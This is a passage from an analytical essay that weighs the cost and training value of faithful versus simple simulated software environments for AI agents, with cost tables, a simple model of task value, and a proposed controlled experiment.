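| Share of the environment | $1,000 | $67 |
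| Task | $2,000 | $200 |
| Computing | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total | $5,400 | $2,667 |

The faithful environment costs 15 times as much to buy, but training in it costs only about twice as much per task. That overstates the cost of fidelity, because $1,800 of the difference comes from the higher price of the tasks themselves. If tasks cost $2,000 in both environments, training in the faithful one would cost 21% more per task.

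Exclusive rights to an environment could cost more than making it faithful. It's unclear from the interviews whether the quoted prices are for non-exclusive sales. If they are, exclusivity would raise the total cost of the faithful version from $5,400 to between $14,400 and $17,400. The extra money would keep the environment from competitors without improving the agent's training.

The result depends heavily on the computing estimate, which is a projection. It applies the output price to the whole transcript, although part of an agent's transcript is tool responses, which providers usually bill at a lower rate. It also assumes the developer's cost equals the selling price, which is right only if the developer could have sold that computing time to customers. A post on Redwood Research's blog gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at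 $0.10 to $1 each. A reader objected that 10,000 rollouts would be more realistic, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same rates.

| Computing per task | Faithful total | Simple total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (lowest Redwood figure) | $3,010 | $277 | 10.9 |
| $480 (Mechanize, one use) | $3,480 | $747 | 4.7 |
| $2,400 (Mechanize, five uses) | $5,400 | $2,667 | 2.0 |
| $10,000 (highest figure from the reader's objection) | $13,000 | $10,267 | 1.3 |

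The second row may be more realistic than it looks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and models are improving quickly, so some tasks won't last for five runs.

### How much better an expensive task has to be

Mechanize's calculation shows that developers can afford good tasks, but not that the tasks are worth buying. For the same money, a developer could train an agent on about twice as many cheap tasks, so an expensive task is worth buying only if the agent learns at least twice as much from it.

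A simple model shows what the argument is missing. Suppose a task with price p teaches an amount proportional to p^α, where α measures how quickly a task improves as the builder spends more on it. With a fixed budget, the total learned is proportional to

p^α / (p + C)

which is highest at p = αC / (1 − α). The best price does rise in proportion to computing costs, as Erdil and colleagues say. But with C at $2,400, it is $2,400 if α is 0.5 and only $267 if α is 0.1. Nobody seems to have measured α, and market prices of $200 to $2,000 are compatible with anything from about 0.08 to 0.45.

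Erdil and colleagues also argue for quality in general, including informative rewards and a wide range of hand-made tasks. A developer could spend money on these instead of on a faithful copy of the software. For example, the agent might learn more if the developer fixed a grader that rejects correct work than if they added Slack's less common menus.

### The case for cheap environments

Automated methods already produce coding tasks in large numbers. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 GitHub pull requests and has a language model write installation instructions for each. About 5% pass automatic checks like those for SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves 21,336 tasks. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each repository by having a model add bugs to working code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Making that many tasks by hand, at $2,000 each,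 would have cost $49 million.

This goes against Mechanize's prediction that leading laboratories would move away from generated tasks, though they may use them alongside other tasks. It also shows that programming environments can be both cheap and realistic, because real repositories are free to copy. There is no comparable public archive for the work of a law firm or an accounts department.

Mechanize points out that even if AI soon made environments and tasks free, computing would still cost $2,400, only 10% less than the simple copy's total of $2,667. Automation would therefore have to make environments better or more varied to change the calculation much.

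Buyers also have trouble judging how faithful an environment is. They can check whether a task is solvable and try to trick its grader, but checking fidelity means comparing the copy with the original, sometimes against the owner's wishes. A researcher also told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure the contractors who write tasks aren't simply using language models. Suppose half of the tasks sold as faithful teach no more than simple ones. The average task would still have to teach twice as much as a simple one to justify its price, so the faithful ones would have to teach about three times as much.

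One faithful copy of Slack costs as much as simple copies of 15 different websites. Simia's results are encouraging and EnvSimBench's are discouraging, but neither study compares one faithful copy with 15 simple ones, so they don't settle which is the better purchase.

### Who gains from which answer

| Speaker | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Cheap tasks waste compute | Mechanize sells environments |
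| Jerry Wu | Environments must keep growing more complex | Halluminate sells them |
| Ali Ansari of micro1 | Accurate tests need the noise of real workplaces | micro1 sells a simulated company |
| Matt Streisfeld of Oak HC/FT | Specialised environments will matter more as agents' tasks get longer | His firm led Halluminate's funding round |
| Marco Mascorro of Andreessen Horowitz | Models now learn through interaction more than from labelled data | His firm led Deeptune's funding round |

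Buyers have the opposite interest, because a laboratory that expects environments to become a commodity would want its suppliers to expect the same. The two sides also overlap, since individual employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in both Halluminate and Bespoke Labs. These interests don't make the claims wrong, but they are a reason to want measurements from someone with no commercial stake in the answer.

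### The missing experiment

No public study seems to have varied the fidelity of an office environment while holding compute fixed and measuring the results on live systems. The closest are Ren and colleagues' tests of training with simulated tools. For web search, training with a simulated tool worked almost as well as training with the real one, but for document retrieval it ended in collapse. Schneider and colleagues found that a realistic clock made a large difference in simple games. Fidelity may therefore matter a lot for some features and hardly at all for others, but none of these experiments involved an agent that could change a company's records.

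A direct test could train copies of one model in three ways, with the same number of rollouts and $2,000 tasks throughout:

| Training | Environments | Tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | One close copy of a product like Slack | 300 | $1.62 million |
| Crude | One simple copy of the same product | The same 300 | $1.34 million |
| Varied | Simple copies of 15 products, including that one | 20 for each | $1.62 million |

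The faithful and varied versions happen to cost the same. Mechanize's $2,400 per task covers five uses, so the researchers could train five models on each version and see how much the results vary by chance. The 300 shared tasks would have to work in both copies of the product. This excludes tasks that only the faithful copy supports, so the test would probably understate that copy's advantage.

The agents would then do new errands in the real product and in a second real product that none had practised on. Reviewers who didn't know how each agent had trained would judge the results and record any damage. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% takes about 1,350 errands per training method in each product, or roughly 8,000 in all.

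If the faithful group clearly beat the crude group in the original product, fidelity would be worth paying for. If the varied group matched the faithful group in the original product and beat it in the unfamiliar one, the 15 cheap copies would be the better purchase. If all three groups scored the same, the money might be better spent on something else, such as better graders.

Training would cost about $4.6 million, less than half a percent of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments. The large labs may already have run similar comparisons, but they have little reason to share the results with their suppliers or competitors.
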